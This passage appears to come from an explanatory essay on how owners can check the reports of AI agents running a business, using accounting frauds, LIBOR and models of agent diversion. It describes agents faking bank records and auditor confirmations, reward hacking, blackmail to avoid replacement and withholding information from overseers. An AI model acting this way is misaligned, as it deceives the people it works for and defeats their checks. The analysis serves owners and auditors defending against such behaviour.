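Pay and dismissal work on people because people want money and jobs. Kolt doubts that this carries over to AI agents. An agent maximises whatever its makers trained it to maximise, and performance pay does not motivate a system with no self-interest. Designers could perhaps give it some, but that would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to control. Rauba and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that the economic theory of rational agents fits language models better than it fits humans, because developers explicitly train the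 models to optimise an objective. In their illustration, a miner offered a bonus of 100 for a rich strike works harder, which raises the firm's expected profit from 1,000 to about 1,433. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a system may optimise very hard for something other than its pay.

The owner of the shop can offer three things in place of wages, and they work differently.

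**Continued use** can act as a threat if the agent cares whether it will still be running the shop next year. It can also act as selection, because an owner who drops agents after bad results and keeps them after good ones will tend to end up with a better agent, even if the agents want nothing. Selection removes incompetent agents as well as disloyal ones, which a bonus cannot do. But it only works if the candidates differ. If the owner replaces one agent with another built on the same model, the new one will probably behave like the old one, and she will take the same loss every year instead of once.

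The threat of replacement can also lead an agent to act against its owner. Rauba and colleagues cite tests by the AI company Anthropic, in simulated settings, where models from every developer it tested resorted in at least some cases to blackmail or leaked sensitive information when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. The owner can discipline an agent that wants to keep its place, but that agent may also search her customers' letters for something to use against her.

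**A budget** means computing time, advertising money or a credit limit. More computing time could work as a wage for an agent with purposes of its own. A budget also limits how much any agent can take, whatever its motives. An agent that can spend 500 a month cannot lose 5,000 a month by spending, so a spending limit may be the most dependable of these tools.

**Training reward** is the closest thing an AI agent has to a contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare the reward function in machine learning with the contract between a principal and a human agent. Both specify what the agent gets for its actions in each situation, and both are incomplete because the people who write them can't anticipate everything. Unlike a wage, which appeals to goals the agent already has, a reward function shapes the goals themselves. But the developer writes the reward function, so the shop owner's verdict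 on the year's results affects the agent only if the developer collects it and trains on it. If the verdict rests on a signal that the agent can write, training will strengthen the agent's tendency to write that signal, as it did with the blocks on the floor. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also raise a more speculative worry, that an advanced system which expects people to revise its reward function may withhold information from them to keep the one it has.

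### The dispute over smarter agents

Economists have found moderate losses in many models of delegation, and some people take this as reassurance about AI in general. The economist Robin Hanson made this case in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, published on Overcoming Bias, which argues against a scenario by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano expects machine learning to become much better at reaching goals that are easy to measure than goals that are not. Companies would increasingly profit by manipulating consumers and capturing regulators. Advisers would persuade investors that their money was doing good, and law enforcement would drive down complaints while giving people a false sense of security. Systems that seek influence would spread because they are good at passing whatever test people set, and people would eventually lose control.

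Hanson replies that losses from delegation plausibly grow in proportion to the activity, so if we do twice as much through agents, we lose about twice as much to them and are still better off. He says economists have found many things that make delegation harder, including hidden actions, noisy results and agents that coordinate easily, but the agent's intelligence isn't among them. Economists usually assume perfectly rational agents, which are as clever as an agent can be, and still get "limited and modest" losses. He doubts that a twelve-year-old monarch would do worse with cleverer advisers, and he thinks anyone who believes AI is different should carry the burden of argument.

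The redesign example shows where Hanson and Christiano disagree. Suppose a more capable agent raises the chance of success from 0.8 to 0.9 when it works, and everything else stays the same. If its reports are honest, the owner keeps 72 instead of 60, and Hanson is right. But a more capable agent may also be better at passing off failures as successes. If f rises along with capability, the owner still gains as long as f stays below 0.375. Above that, she would have been better off with the less capable agent that reported honestly. Economists who assume perfect rationality let the agent choose perfectly from a fixed list of actions, whereas Christiano worries that a more capable agent will have more actions to choose from.

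Two researchers who put the question to several contract theorists came to a similar view. In most of the models, the principal knows every action open to the agent, so the agent can never do something the principal hadn't thought of. The researchers found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. The models' conclusions also change a good deal when their assumptions change slightly. The researchers concluded that the literature offers little evidence for or against Christiano's view, and they suggested new models that would offer more. Hanson replied that one can object to the assumptions of any theory, and that if such ignorance caused a large share of real agency problems, economists would have had every reason to model it.

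Another critic disputed the child monarch example. Edward V of England became king at twelve, and the uncle appointed as his protector took the throne from him within months. Advisers have deposed adult rulers too, so such cases are evidence about clever advisers only if child rulers fell more often than adult ones. Whatever the rate, the economic models assume courts and police that punish an agent that goes too far, and Hanson's conclusion holds only where something similar restrains AI agents.

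This argument assumes that the owner can act on a bad reading. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list court penalties, social sanctions, and cutting off a valuable relationship as the usual means of enforcement. The shop's owner relies on the last, which works only while she can cut the agent off. An agent that holds the only password to the bank account and the only copy of the supplier list can pay her 20 and stay. People would plausibly notice an agent they could not dismiss, and stop using such agents, if it were openly defiant from the start, but this is much less plausible if it pays 70 until it no longer has to.

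### Losses that fall on other people

All of these limits apply only to the owner's money. Suppose her agent cuts costs by fitting refurbished grinders with poor mains cables. The yearly payment still arrives on time, perhaps a little larger, but some customers have kitchen fires. If the shop is a limited company, the law normally caps her loss at what she put in, and anything beyond that falls on the customers or their insurers. The threshold of 70 gives her no warning, because a business can pay its owner reliably for years while endangering its customers.

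Christiano also worries about harm beyond the owner's loss. He told the two researchers that his scenario does not require unusually large losses in any single relationship. AI systems could collect ordinary ones, and the harm would come later, from what they did with the accumulated money and influence. Economists who measure agency losses don't count what the agent does with its share. If one AI system ran ten thousand shops like this one, with the payments in thousands of euros, and held back the 30 that each owner's rule allows, it would have 300 million euros a year to spend, even though each owner had received her 70.

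## Cash and bank balances

The grinder shop's owner wants evidence of results that her agent cannot invent, and people usually look first to money in the bank. The bank records the balance, so the agent doesn't write that number. A balance of 9,000 euros means the bank owes the shop 9,000 euros, so the bank loses money if it records too much and hears complaints if it records too little.

A payment also appears in at least two sets of books. When a café pays a shop 400 euros, the café's bank deducts the money from the café's account, the shop's bank adds it to the shop's account, and the café's bookkeeper records the payment. An agent that invents a payment has to falsify records at firms where it has no access, or hope that nobody compares the records.

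The owner can also check that money is real by spending it, which she can't do with a profit figure. If she transfers 5,000 euros to her own account and pays a roofer with it, she knows the money was there. She doesn't need an auditor or any knowledge of coffee grinders to do this.

### Cash and profit

Under *accrual accounting*, a firm records a sale when it delivers the goods and a cost when it uses what it bought, regardless of when the money moves. The resulting profit depends on estimates, which the firm's managers usually make.

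Suppose that in December the agent sells fifty grinders to a café chain for 5,000 euros, payable in March. The grinders cost the shop 3,000 euros, which it has already paid. At the end of the year the accounts show a profit of 2,000 on the deal, while the bank account is down by 3,000. The agent then has to estimate how much of the 5,000 will arrive. If it expects half, the profit turns into a loss of 500, and if it expects nothing, the loss is 3,000. So the agent can move the year's result by up to 5,000 euros without forging anything, just by being hopeful. American audit rules tell auditors to presume a risk of fraud in the way a company records its revenue, as PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023) notes. (The PCAOB, or Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States.)

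Cash has the opposite weakness. If the café chain pays in March as promised, December was a good month, even though the bank balance made it look terrible. Accrual profit is the more valid measure over a short period, but cash is harder for the agent to write. This difference in validity shrinks with time. By April the deal has either added 2,000 euros to the account or taken 3,000 out, so no one has to estimate whether the chain will pay. An owner who judges her agent once a year therefore loses much less accuracy by watching cash than one who judges every month.

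### What a correct balance leaves out

A bank balance changes for several reasons at once:

change in balance = receipts from customers − payments for running the business + borrowing − repayments + assets sold − assets bought + money the owner puts in − money she takes out.

A bank records every payment as money in or money out, and the firm classifies which payments come from trading. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, described an abuse of this classification when it sued Parmalat, an Italian dairy group that collapsed in December 2003. According to the SEC's *First Amended Complaint*, one Parmalat subsidiary would lend money to another that was losing money, and the borrower would record the loan as a reduction in its expenses, which made the business appear to have improved.

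The grinder shop's balance could rise by 10,000 euros in a month in at least six ways other than selling more grinders at a profit.

| Where the 10,000 euros came from | What the balance leaves out | Who outside the shop knows |
|---|---|---|
| A loan in the shop's name | 10,000 to repay, with interest | The lender |
| Invoices the agent has not paid | Unpaid bills, and perhaps worse terms next year | The suppliers |
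| The sale of the workshop's lathe | The shop has no lathe | The buyer |
| Vouchers for grinders next spring | Grinders that the shop still has to deliver | The voucher holders |
| Customers' unpaid invoices, sold to a finance company with a promise to cover any that go bad | The promise | The finance company |
| Another business that the agent also runs | The money may have to go back | The sender's bank |

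In each row, a different party outside the shop knows the missing fact. The shop's bank can help with the first row if it is the lender, and it can identify the account the money came from, but it has no way of knowing about the lathe.

### False balances at Parmalat and Wirecard

At the end of 2002, Parmalat claimed to hold 3.95 billion euros in cash and securities in a Bank of America account in New York, under the name of Bonlat, a subsidiary in the Cayman Islands. Bonlat's auditors certified its accounts relying on a confirmation that seemed to come from the bank. According to the SEC, Parmalat had forged the confirmation and the account did not exist. Parmalat had also forged statements for the account, so auditors who trusted the documents had no reason to doubt the figures.

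In 2001 investors asked why Parmalat kept selling bonds when it had so much cash, and the company assured them in writing that most of the money was in "high quality investments in solid European jurisdictions". In December 2003 it failed to repay a bond of 150 million euros, though its last annual accounts showed more than twenty times that sum in cash and securities. The founder's son then told a New York investment firm that the company really had only about 500 million. The matter was settled when the auditors, under pressure from Italy's market regulator, asked Bank of America about the account and the bank replied in a three-line fax that it didn't have it. The bank would presumably have given the same answer a year earlier if the question had reached it.

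Wirecard, a German payment company, controlled the channel between the bank and its auditor, Ernst & Young (EY). It said that partner firms processed card payments for it in Asia and that a trustee managed escrow accounts holding large sums from this business. City A.M.'s *German regulator examines EY over Wirecard audits* cites a Financial Times report that between 2016 and 2018 EY did not check with the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the cash, and relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and the trustee.

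EY came close to discovering the problem in 2016, when the trustee, Citadelle, sent a reply that did not support Wirecard's books. According to The Irish Times (2023), Wirecard's head of accounting told EY that the reply covered only "direct cash" and not "trustee cash", and that a second confirmation would surely follow because Citadelle always split this work between two departments. Citadelle sent the second confirmation, for 150 million euros, to Wirecard the same day. A senior colleague in finance later told prosecutors that they didn't know what "direct cash" meant. Bellenhaus, a former Wirecard manager, told judges in Munich that in later years he made bank statements and confirmations in Citadelle's name himself, so Wirecard was writing the trustee's records as well as its own.

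The evidence for Wirecard's sales also came partly from the trustee. A special investigator for the German parliament concluded that the auditors seem to have checked the revenue only indirectly, through balance confirmations from the partner firms and the trustee, according to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report*. The cash balance was therefore very little help in confirming the sales, because both figures depended on the same few people.

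In June 2020, two Asian banks could not find accounts that were supposed to hold about 1.9 billion euros for Wirecard (Fortune, 2020). Wirecard admitted that the money probably didn't exist and filed for insolvency. Lawmakers who investigated the collapse accused EY, Wirecard's auditor, and the finance minister of numerous failings (Associated Press, 2021). A Munich court has since voided the 2017 and 2018 accounts for overstating assets, without needing to decide whether anyone had forged particular bank confirmations (BTW Media). Direct contact with the banks exposed this fraud too, and EY could have contacted them years earlier.

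### Real money at Luckin Coffee and Carillion

Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain then listed in New York, is a harder case because much of the money really moved, in staged payments that a bank would record. The SEC's *Luckin Coffee Agrees to Pay $180 Million Penalty to Settle Accounting Fraud* (2020) alleges that the company invented more than $300 million of retail sales between April 2019 and January 2020, using related parties as buyers. Luckin settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Restaurant Business' *Luckin Coffee agrees to $180M SEC fine to settle fraud allegations* describes the three schemes. Employees and their relatives bought coffee coupons with money that others had transferred to them. Four corporate accounts did the same on a larger scale, and shell companies signed sham agreements to buy coupons for resale. Luckin then recorded that customers had redeemed the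 coupons, though nobody had ordered any coffee.

Auditors use the term *round-tripping* for sending money out of a firm and bringing it back as sales. An investors' lawsuit brought by the law firm Kessler Topaz (2020), drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, describes such a loop at Luckin. Little-known companies bought vouchers in bulk, sometimes overnight, and Luckin paid other companies that it listed as suppliers of raw materials, delivery or staff. One man owned 60 per cent of a regular voucher buyer and 95 per cent of a supplier. If 100,000 yuan goes round such a loop twenty times in a quarter, the firm receives twenty genuine payments and records 2 million yuan in sales and 2 million in costs, but its bank balance ends where it began.

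A company that sends money out as false costs and takes it back as false revenue increases its reported sales but not its profit. Luckin Coffee's *Luckin Announces the Substantial Completion of the Internal Investigation* (2020) reports 2.12 billion yuan of false revenue for 2019 and 1.34 billion of false costs. The 0.78 billion difference can't have come from such a loop, so it must have come from some mixture of outside money that stayed in the company, sales that nobody had paid for and false records. The SEC did allege that employees altered bank records. A call to the bank would have exposed the altered records, but to expose the loop, the caller would also have had to ask who the payers and payees were and look up their owners.

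Luckin's true balance was also large. When liquidators arrived in 2020, the company estimated that it had 780 million dollars in unrestricted cash, according to the South China Morning Post. The cash can hardly have come from selling coffee, because the company was losing money even on its inflated figures. It had raised more than 864 million dollars from investors during the fraud.

People counting customers first publicly exposed Luckin's inflated sales. An anonymous report, which the investment firm Muddy Waters published in January 2020, was based on 11,260 hours of video that about 1,500 people had gathered from the chain's shops. It estimated that Luckin had inflated the number of items sold per shop per day by at least 69 per cent in the third quarter of 2019. Luckin denied this, but its external auditors later found fabricated transactions during the annual audit, and the company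 admitted to them in April.

Carillion, a British construction and services company, shows that a company can have real cash and real customers and still do harm by the way it raises cash. Two House of Commons committees that investigated its collapse in 2018 found that it paid its suppliers late as a matter of policy and stretched the delays across its reporting dates. Its standard terms gave it 120 days to pay. A bank would have confirmed the resulting balances, but the suppliers had known for years how long they were waiting. The trouble came out in July 2017, when Carillion wrote £845 million off the value of its contracts. Six months later it went into liquidation with £29 million in cash and almost £7 billion in liabilities.

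Of the four routes, this is choosing the measure. If the grinder shop buys parts for 3,000 euros a month and pays after 30 days, it owes its suppliers 3,000 at any time. If the agent starts paying after 90 days, the shop owes 9,000 and its bank balance is 6,000 higher. This delay raises the balance only once. To add another 6,000 next quarter, the agent has to make the suppliers wait 150 days, and by then some of them will want cash on delivery. Skipping the service on the workshop's machines similarly adds 400 euros a month until one of them breaks. Parmalat also used a version of this. It sold customers' unpaid invoices and took about 500 million euros of debt off its books, claiming that the buyer had taken on the risk. According to the SEC, Parmalat still had to make sure that the invoices got paid.

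### Asking the bank directly

Auditors try to catch false balances by *confirmation*, which means writing to the outside party that holds the money and asking how much there is. The PCAOB's current standard applies to audits of financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. For cash that a third party holds, the auditor must either obtain a confirmation or look directly at the records of a "knowledgeable external source". The auditor must choose the accounts, send the request and receive the answer without the company in between. If the answer goes to anyone else first, the auditor asks for it again. A spoken answer does not count. By this standard, the second Citadelle email would not have counted until Citadelle had sent it to EY.

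The standard also lists signs that someone may have intercepted or altered a reply. The reply may come from an address other than the one on the request, carry no signature, or lack a copy of the original request. A blank form, on which the bank fills in the balance, may be better evidence than a form that states a figure and asks the bank to agree, but fewer people complete it because it takes more work. A request that needs an answer only if the other side disagrees gives much weaker evidence, since silence may just mean that nobody opened the letter. When a company sends and receives its confirmations electronically through a go-between, the auditor must find out whether the company could override the go-between's controls, and must not use the go-between if the company could.

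Most of this was not new. The older American rule already required auditors to keep control of confirmations, and the Federal Register (2023) lists enforcement cases over this requirement and continued inspection findings among the reasons for replacing the rule. Auditors also control the requests under the international counterpart, ISA 505. The international standards did not change when the American one did, as IAS Plus noted at the time. Under them, auditors are to consider whether outside confirmation is needed, while the American standard now sets the expectation that they obtain it for cash or else access the holder's records directly.

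Confirmation would have exposed the fraud at Parmalat. It would have exposed the fraud at Wirecard only if the auditor had written to the banks as well as the trustee, and the standard leaves that partly to the auditor's judgment. A trustee could qualify as a knowledgeable external source. The auditor should consider any reason to doubt the trustee's objectivity, and the substance of the arrangement as well as its form, but the standard doesn't explicitly require the auditor to ask the bank in every case.

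Other gaps come from what the auditor asks the bank. When writing to a bank about cash, the auditor should *consider* also asking about credit lines, other debts and guarantees, depending on the risk. The bank's reply won't show a loan from another lender. It gives the balance on one date, so it won't reveal that an agent raised its year-end balance by paying suppliers on 2 January instead of 30 December. It also doesn't show whether the payers were customers. The standard suggests that auditors consider confirming the terms of complex or unusual transactions, including secret side agreements, when these carry a significant risk of misstatement. Such requests might have reached Luckin's bulk buyers, but the replies would have come from friends of the company.

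The grinder shop is too small for any of this to be compulsory, but its owner can do the useful part herself by logging in to the bank's secure site and viewing the account. The PCAOB lists the same check, done by an auditor, among the alternatives when a confirmation fails.

### When the agent holds the login

The frauds at Parmalat, Wirecard and Luckin needed many people. Luckin dismissed its chief executive, its chief operating officer and 12 other employees, and disciplined 15 more. People who commit fraud together email each other, and the investors' lawsuit cites a report that Luckin's auditors found many such emails, including some in which executives approved false transactions. Former shop managers remembered that receipt numbers skipped, so the second cup of the day might be number four. A participant in the Wirecard fraud later described the forgeries to a court.

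When one AI agent holds the bank login, keeps the books and answers the auditor, there is no colleague to question what "direct cash" means or accomplice to confess. Logs kept by someone else could take the place of the emails. Accountants normally separate these jobs so that one person's record checks another's, and the owner can do the same by withholding some permissions from the agent.

In April 2025, Visa and Mastercard each announced a way for AI agents to pay with a customer's card, within limits the customer sets. These limits don't ensure that what the agent later reports is true.

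Bellenhaus had to produce documents that would pass an auditor's inspection. An AI system can now generate a bank statement in seconds that agrees with the ledger, the invoices and last month's emails. When one agent could have written all of these documents, their appearance and even their consistency are poor evidence, so the owner has to judge a statement by how it reached her. The same is true of what she sees on a screen. If she opens the bank's website in a browser that the agent operates, she may be looking at a picture the agent made, like the fake diamonds on the grid in Everitt and colleagues' experiment.

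Suppose the auditor wants to confirm a balance with the bank and asks the agent for the bank's contact details. The agent could register a web address that resembles the bank's, wait a plausible two days, and reply from the address the request went to, with a signature and the original request attached. That reply would show none of the PCAOB's three signs of interception. Leaving the balance blank for the bank to fill in wouldn't help, since the agent knows which figure its own ledger needs. The PCAOB standard tells the auditor to make sure the request is properly addressed. With an AI agent, this clerical step is the main safeguard, and the auditor has to take the address from a source the agent can't edit.

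The owner's own login helps less with circular payments, because the transactions on her screen are real. Suppose the agent sets up a second company and sends 2,000 euros from the shop to that company and back once a day, as Luckin did with its voucher buyers. After thirty days the shop has recorded 60,000 euros of sales and the same amount in purchases. If payment fees are 1.5 per cent of each sale, this costs 900 euros. Receipts will show growth, but the account will hold 900 euros less than it otherwise would have. This is a practical reason for the owner to rely on the yearly payment she takes out and to use receipts only to explain it. She still has to check that the agent isn't paying her out of the shop's own capital.

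An agent that runs several shops could also mislead their owners by moving the same 10,000 euros into the account of whichever shop's owner is about to check her balance. Each owner would log in with her own credentials and see a correct figure from a real bank. This stops working once the owners start withdrawing money and keeping it, because the same 10,000 euros can be paid out only once.

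## Prices set by other people

A bank balance reflects only payments that have already happened. If the grinder shop's agent spends 20,000 euros on training the workshop to repair espresso machines as well, the balance falls by that amount whether or not the training was a good idea, and the owner may need three years of receipts to find out. She could also ask what someone would pay for the shop today. Before naming a price, a buyer has to estimate how the shop will do over the next three years, and he loses his own money if he gets it wrong.

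Prices also change how an agent behaves, even when nobody uses them to judge it. If repaired grinders start selling for twice as much, an hour the agent spends on something else costs the shop more profit, so an agent that cares about that profit has more reason to do the repairs. A price can affect an agent's behavior without being evidence about the agent, and vice versa. The going rate for second-hand grinders affects what the agent works on, but it would be the same if the agent were bad at its job. The price of a share in the shop would be evidence about the agent even if the agent took no interest in it.

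### What a share price adds to the accounts

*Market Liquidity and Performance Monitoring* (Holmstrom and Tirole, 1993) shows that a company's share price contains information about its performance that can't be extracted from its current or future profits. This seems odd, because an owner who waits long enough sees all of those profits.

Suppose the grinder shop has grown into a company with listed shares. In March an investor visits the workshop, finds few returned grinders on the shelf, concludes that the repairs are good and buys shares, which raises the price a little. In autumn a flood ruins the warehouse, and profits are terrible for two years. Those profits reflect the flood as well as the agent's work, but the March price doesn't reflect the flood, which hadn't happened yet.

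Holmström's informativeness principle implies that a price can help even if it is the less accurate measure of the agent's contribution. Suppose profit measures that contribution with a typical error of 30,000 euros, and the share price measures it with an independent typical error of 40,000 euros. An owner who weights profit at 0.64 and the price at 0.36 gets a typical error of 24,000 euros, smaller than either measure's alone.

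According to lecture notes on *Market Liquidity and Performance Monitoring*, speculators investigate a listed company because they can profit by trading on what they find. The company can then use this information by linking its manager's pay to the share price. The speculators profit at the expense of other shareholders, who expect this and pay less for the shares when the company first sells them.

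The speculators also need other people to trade with. In the standard model of such trading, which Kyle published in 1985, one informed trader hides his orders among those of people who trade for other reasons, such as needing cash. His expected profit is half the typical gap between the share's true value and its expected value, times the typical size of the other people's net orders. With a gap of 2 euros and net orders of 1,000 shares, he expects to make 1,000 euros, so he will do research that costs him 800. If the net orders shrink to 500 shares, he expects only 500 euros and won't do the research.

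Holmstrom and Tirole conclude that concentrated ownership weakens this kind of monitoring because it leaves fewer shares to trade. The grinder shop is the extreme case. Its owner holds all of it and nobody trades it, so no speculator will count the returned grinders on the workshop shelf for her.

### How an agent can move a price

Even where a market exists, the agent may be one of the traders. Suppose the listed company has 100,000 shares, most of them held by the founder, and about 200 trade each day at around 10 euros. Just before the exchange closes, the agent spends 3,600 euros from the marketing budget on 300 shares at 12 euros. This raises the company's market value, which is the last price times the number of shares, by 200,000 euros, and the agent has overpaid by only 600. If 20,000 shares traded every day, the same purchase would barely move the price. An owner can defend against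 this by using the average price over a month instead of the last price on a day the agent can predict. To hold the price at 12 for a month, the agent would have to keep buying from everyone willing to sell at 12.

Many assets have no market price, so accountants have to estimate one. American and international accounting rules sort these "fair values" into three levels by the source of their inputs.

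| Level | Inputs to the value | Example from the shop | What the agent controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quoted prices for identical assets in an active market | Government bonds that the shop holds | Almost nothing |
| 2 | Other inputs that outsiders can observe, such as prices of similar assets | A lathe like several that dealers sold this year | Which sales count as similar |
| 3 | Inputs nobody outside can observe, including the holder's own assumptions | A licence to use the shop's repair method | The assumptions |

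If the licence should bring in 10,000 euros a year for ever, and the agent discounts future income at 10 per cent, the licence is worth 100,000 euros. At 8 per cent it is worth 125,000. If the agent also assumes that the income will grow by 2 per cent a year, the value is about 167,000. Under the rules, firms must disclose the important assumptions behind Level 3 values, so an expert can argue with them, but the owner can't look up the right answer. A Level 3 value is the agent's own estimate rather than a market price, so it is no better as evidence than the agent's monthly email.

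The agent can also influence what other traders believe. Outside investors bought Luckin Coffee's shares with their own money, but the price was wrong because they relied on sales figures that the company had invented. Luckin had no need to rig the market. The team that filmed Luckin's customers did the speculators' job of collecting information that the company had not supplied. A manager who talks to investors can make the share price more accurate, but can also use those conversations to push it up before a pay review.

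### LIBOR and SOFR

Traders could change one interest-rate benchmark by giving an opinion and another only by trading. The first was LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, which banks wrote into mortgages, company loans and derivatives worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. Every working day, each bank on a panel of large banks named the rate at which it thought it could borrow from other banks. The administrator dropped the highest and lowest quarters of the answers and averaged the rest. On many days, hardly any of the panel banks had actually borrowed for three months or a year, so they had to estimate.

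Discarding the extremes does little to stop a dishonest bank from moving the benchmark. Suppose eight banks submit 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and so on up to 2.07 per cent. The middle four average 2.035. If the bank that submitted 2.07 submits 1.90 instead, the administrator still discards its submission, but the middle four are now 2.01 to 2.04, and their average falls by a hundredth of a percentage point to 2.025. If the bank owes the three-month rate on 100 billion dollars of contracts, it saves 2.5 million dollars.

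In 2012 British and American authorities fined Barclays about 290 million pounds over its interest-rate submissions. Barclays had changed some of them at the request of its own derivatives traders. During the financial crisis it had also submitted low rates so that it would not look desperate for money.

The main American replacement is SOFR, the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York has published since 2018. It is the volume-weighted median rate on overnight loans secured by American government bonds. Suppose lenders make 1,000 billion dollars of these loans in a day, 460 billion of them at 4.29 per cent or less, and the median is 4.30. To bring the median down to 4.29, someone would have to lend another 80 billion dollars in cash at 4.29 per cent or less, rather than just give an opinion.

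SOFR measures something different, though. LIBOR was supposed to reflect the risk that a bank might fail, which suited lenders who wanted a benchmark that rose with their own borrowing costs in a banking crisis. SOFR is the price of a very safe overnight loan. It can also jump for reasons unrelated to a borrower's affairs, as in September 2019, when a shortage of cash pushed it above 5 per cent for a day. Replacing LIBOR with SOFR made the benchmark much harder to write but, for some lenders, less valid.

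### Prices that make useful work pay

SOFR and share prices give an owner useful evidence. Prices can also make an agent's useful work more or less rewarding. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, studies this second function in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) and asks how far market prices can restrain AI agents whose owners cannot control what they do.

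In his model, each of many small firms gives an AI agent a fixed amount of computing capacity, A. The agent puts part of it, a, into useful work and diverts the rest, b, to an unauthorised task that earns it a "proxy score", such as passing a test without doing the work the test is for. Then the firm hires workers and produces. The agent chooses b to maximise

m × profit + ψ log(1 + b/b₀),

where ψ is the weight it puts on the proxy score, b₀ sets how quickly extra diversion loses its appeal, and m is the share of profit that it expects the firm to keep after possible disasters. The owner knows all this but can't enforce how the agent uses the capacity. The grinder shop's agent might spend some of its computing time on climbing a public leaderboard of shop-running agents. It stops when the profit it gives up with one more unit of capacity equals the gain in its score, which is ψ/(b₀ + b).

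If every agent diverts more, useful AI work becomes scarce and each remaining unit is worth more. With less AI help, firms also want fewer workers, so wages fall until everyone has a job again. Cheaper labour makes the remaining AI work more profitable still. With the production figures in Pinter's illustration, halving useful capacity raises the value of the next unit by 59 per cent if wages stay the same, and by 74 per cent once they fall. Diversion therefore costs the agent more as total diversion rises, even though nobody is watching the agent. If ψ is small enough, the agent diverts nothing, even though it would like a better score.

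Prices of goods can have the same effect. Pinter extends the model to two industries, such as software and devices. When device makers install more AI capacity and produce more devices, software becomes relatively scarce, its price rises, and agents in software firms return some capacity to useful work. In his numerical example, this effect is strong enough that expansion in one of the two industries reduces diversion overall. The effect disappears when buyers can easily replace one good with the other.

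The formula assumes that the agent cares about its real profit, perhaps because revenue pays for its computing time. An agent that cared only about the score would ignore the price of grinders. If the agent cared instead about the profit figure in a ledger that it writes itself, a higher price for useful work would not restrain it, because it could enter a false profit and still divert the capacity.

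### When everybody expects a disaster

Pinter then adds a risk that all firms share. The more capacity agents divert in total, the more likely a common loss that destroys part of everyone's income. One of his examples is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which OpenAI's agents harmed a company that hadn't deployed them. The loss reduces profits but not the proxy score, because an agent that has passed its test keeps the credit. If an agent expects a disaster, m falls, and useful work becomes somewhat less attractive relative to the score.

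So an agent's choice depends on what it expects the other agents to do, and more than one set of expectations can turn out to be correct. In Pinter's example, a common loss destroys 99 per cent of output, and the same agents with the same technology can reach any of three outcomes. The diversion figures below are his, and the rest follow from his formulas.

| Capacity diverted | Chance of the common loss | Share of profit an agent expects its firm to keep | Output before any loss (1 = no diversion) |
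|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 86% | 0.99 |
| 35% | 83% | 18% | 0.92 |
| 87% | 99% | 2% | 0.66 |

When agents expect little diversion, they expect to keep their profits, so they do useful work and divert little. When they expect a lot of diversion, they think a disaster will probably wipe out their profits, so they divert a lot. The agents are equally misaligned in both cases. The middle row is unstable because a small error in expectations grows until the economy ends up in one of the other two. The model does not determine which one.

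Without any shared risk, the same agents would divert about 1.4 per cent of capacity, so in the good outcome the feedback roughly doubles a small diversion.

An owner in the model can pay for checks, such as hidden tests, that lower ψ. In the illustration ψ is 0.023. Cutting it by 13 per cent, to 0.020, makes zero diversion possible, but the agents could still end up in the disastrous outcome together. Ruling that out takes a cut of about 27 per cent, to below about 0.017.

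When every firm verifies at once, useful production expands, firms compete for workers, and wages rise. AI work then becomes less profitable, so the agents' temptation to divert partly returns. If there were no shared risk, owners would buy slightly too much verification from society's point of view. Pinter finds that if all firms together move a little money from AI capacity to verification, people are better off, because diversion and risk fall without any loss of useful output.

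The restraint works partly because each agent is too small to affect wages. Pinter also considers a single controller that directs the agents of many firms, as a large AI provider might, and knows that its decisions move prices. The wage is then no longer a price that other people set. Diverting capacity at all the client firms lowers their wage bill, which reduces the cost of diversion. It also raises the chance of a disaster that would hit all the clients, which gives the controller a reason to hold back.

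Which effect is larger depends on the size of the shared risk. At the 3 per cent outcome in the illustration, where that risk is large, a controller that ran a tenth of all firms would value useful work 2.4 times as highly as a small agent does. With no shared risk, it would value useful work 0.96 times as highly as a small agent does and would divert slightly more.

Pinter did not measure how much capacity real agents divert. To get plausible numbers, he asked four AI models (a Claude, a Gemini, a GPT and a Grok), three times each, to imagine 10,000 software firms over one year. Each of the twelve central answers leads to a single outcome, with agents diverting between 1 and 6.6 per cent of capacity and a chance of a common loss between 0.1 and 1.3 per cent. He points out that the low diversion comes from the models' answers, and that his own calculation adds only the small effect of the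 shared risk. The models also described some worse scenarios, and in two of them the chance of a loss was about 68 and 83 per cent.

With the AI systems' central answers, the wage effect is stronger than the fear of a disaster, so a common controller would divert more than independent agents. This result is a guess, because it rests on AI systems' guesses about how badly AI systems behave. For an owner who wants outside evidence about agents, it is useful only as an example of how the model works.

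### When the other traders are AI agents

A price reflects independent judgment only if the people on the other side of the trade decide for themselves. Many sellers already let software set their prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) notes that automatic repricing programs are widespread on Amazon Marketplace, and *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) cites Delta Air Lines' announcement that generative AI sets some of its domestic fares.

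Economists call prices *supracompetitive* when they are above the level that competition would produce. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) traces the idea of "algorithmic collusion", in which independent pricing programs learn to keep prices supracompetitive, to about 2015. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues made the idea famous with an experiment in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They let simple programs compete in a simulated market over very many rounds. Each program used Q-learning, keeping a table of how well each price had worked in each situation and trying random prices less often as time passed. The programs could see last round's prices but couldn't send messages, and nobody had told them to cooperate.

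Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale where 0 is the profit under competition and 100 is the profit if the sellers acted as one monopolist. Profits averaged about 85 with two programs, 64 with three and 56 with four. To find out why, they forced one program to cut its price for a single round. Its rival cut its price too, and both prices then rose again over the following rounds. The programs had learned to punish a price cut, which is how human cartels stop members from undercutting each other.

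*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, by Assad, Clark and colleagues, reports similar evidence from a real market, German petrol stations. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only after all of them had adopted pricing software. No register of adoption dates existed, so the researchers inferred them from sudden changes in how stations set prices.

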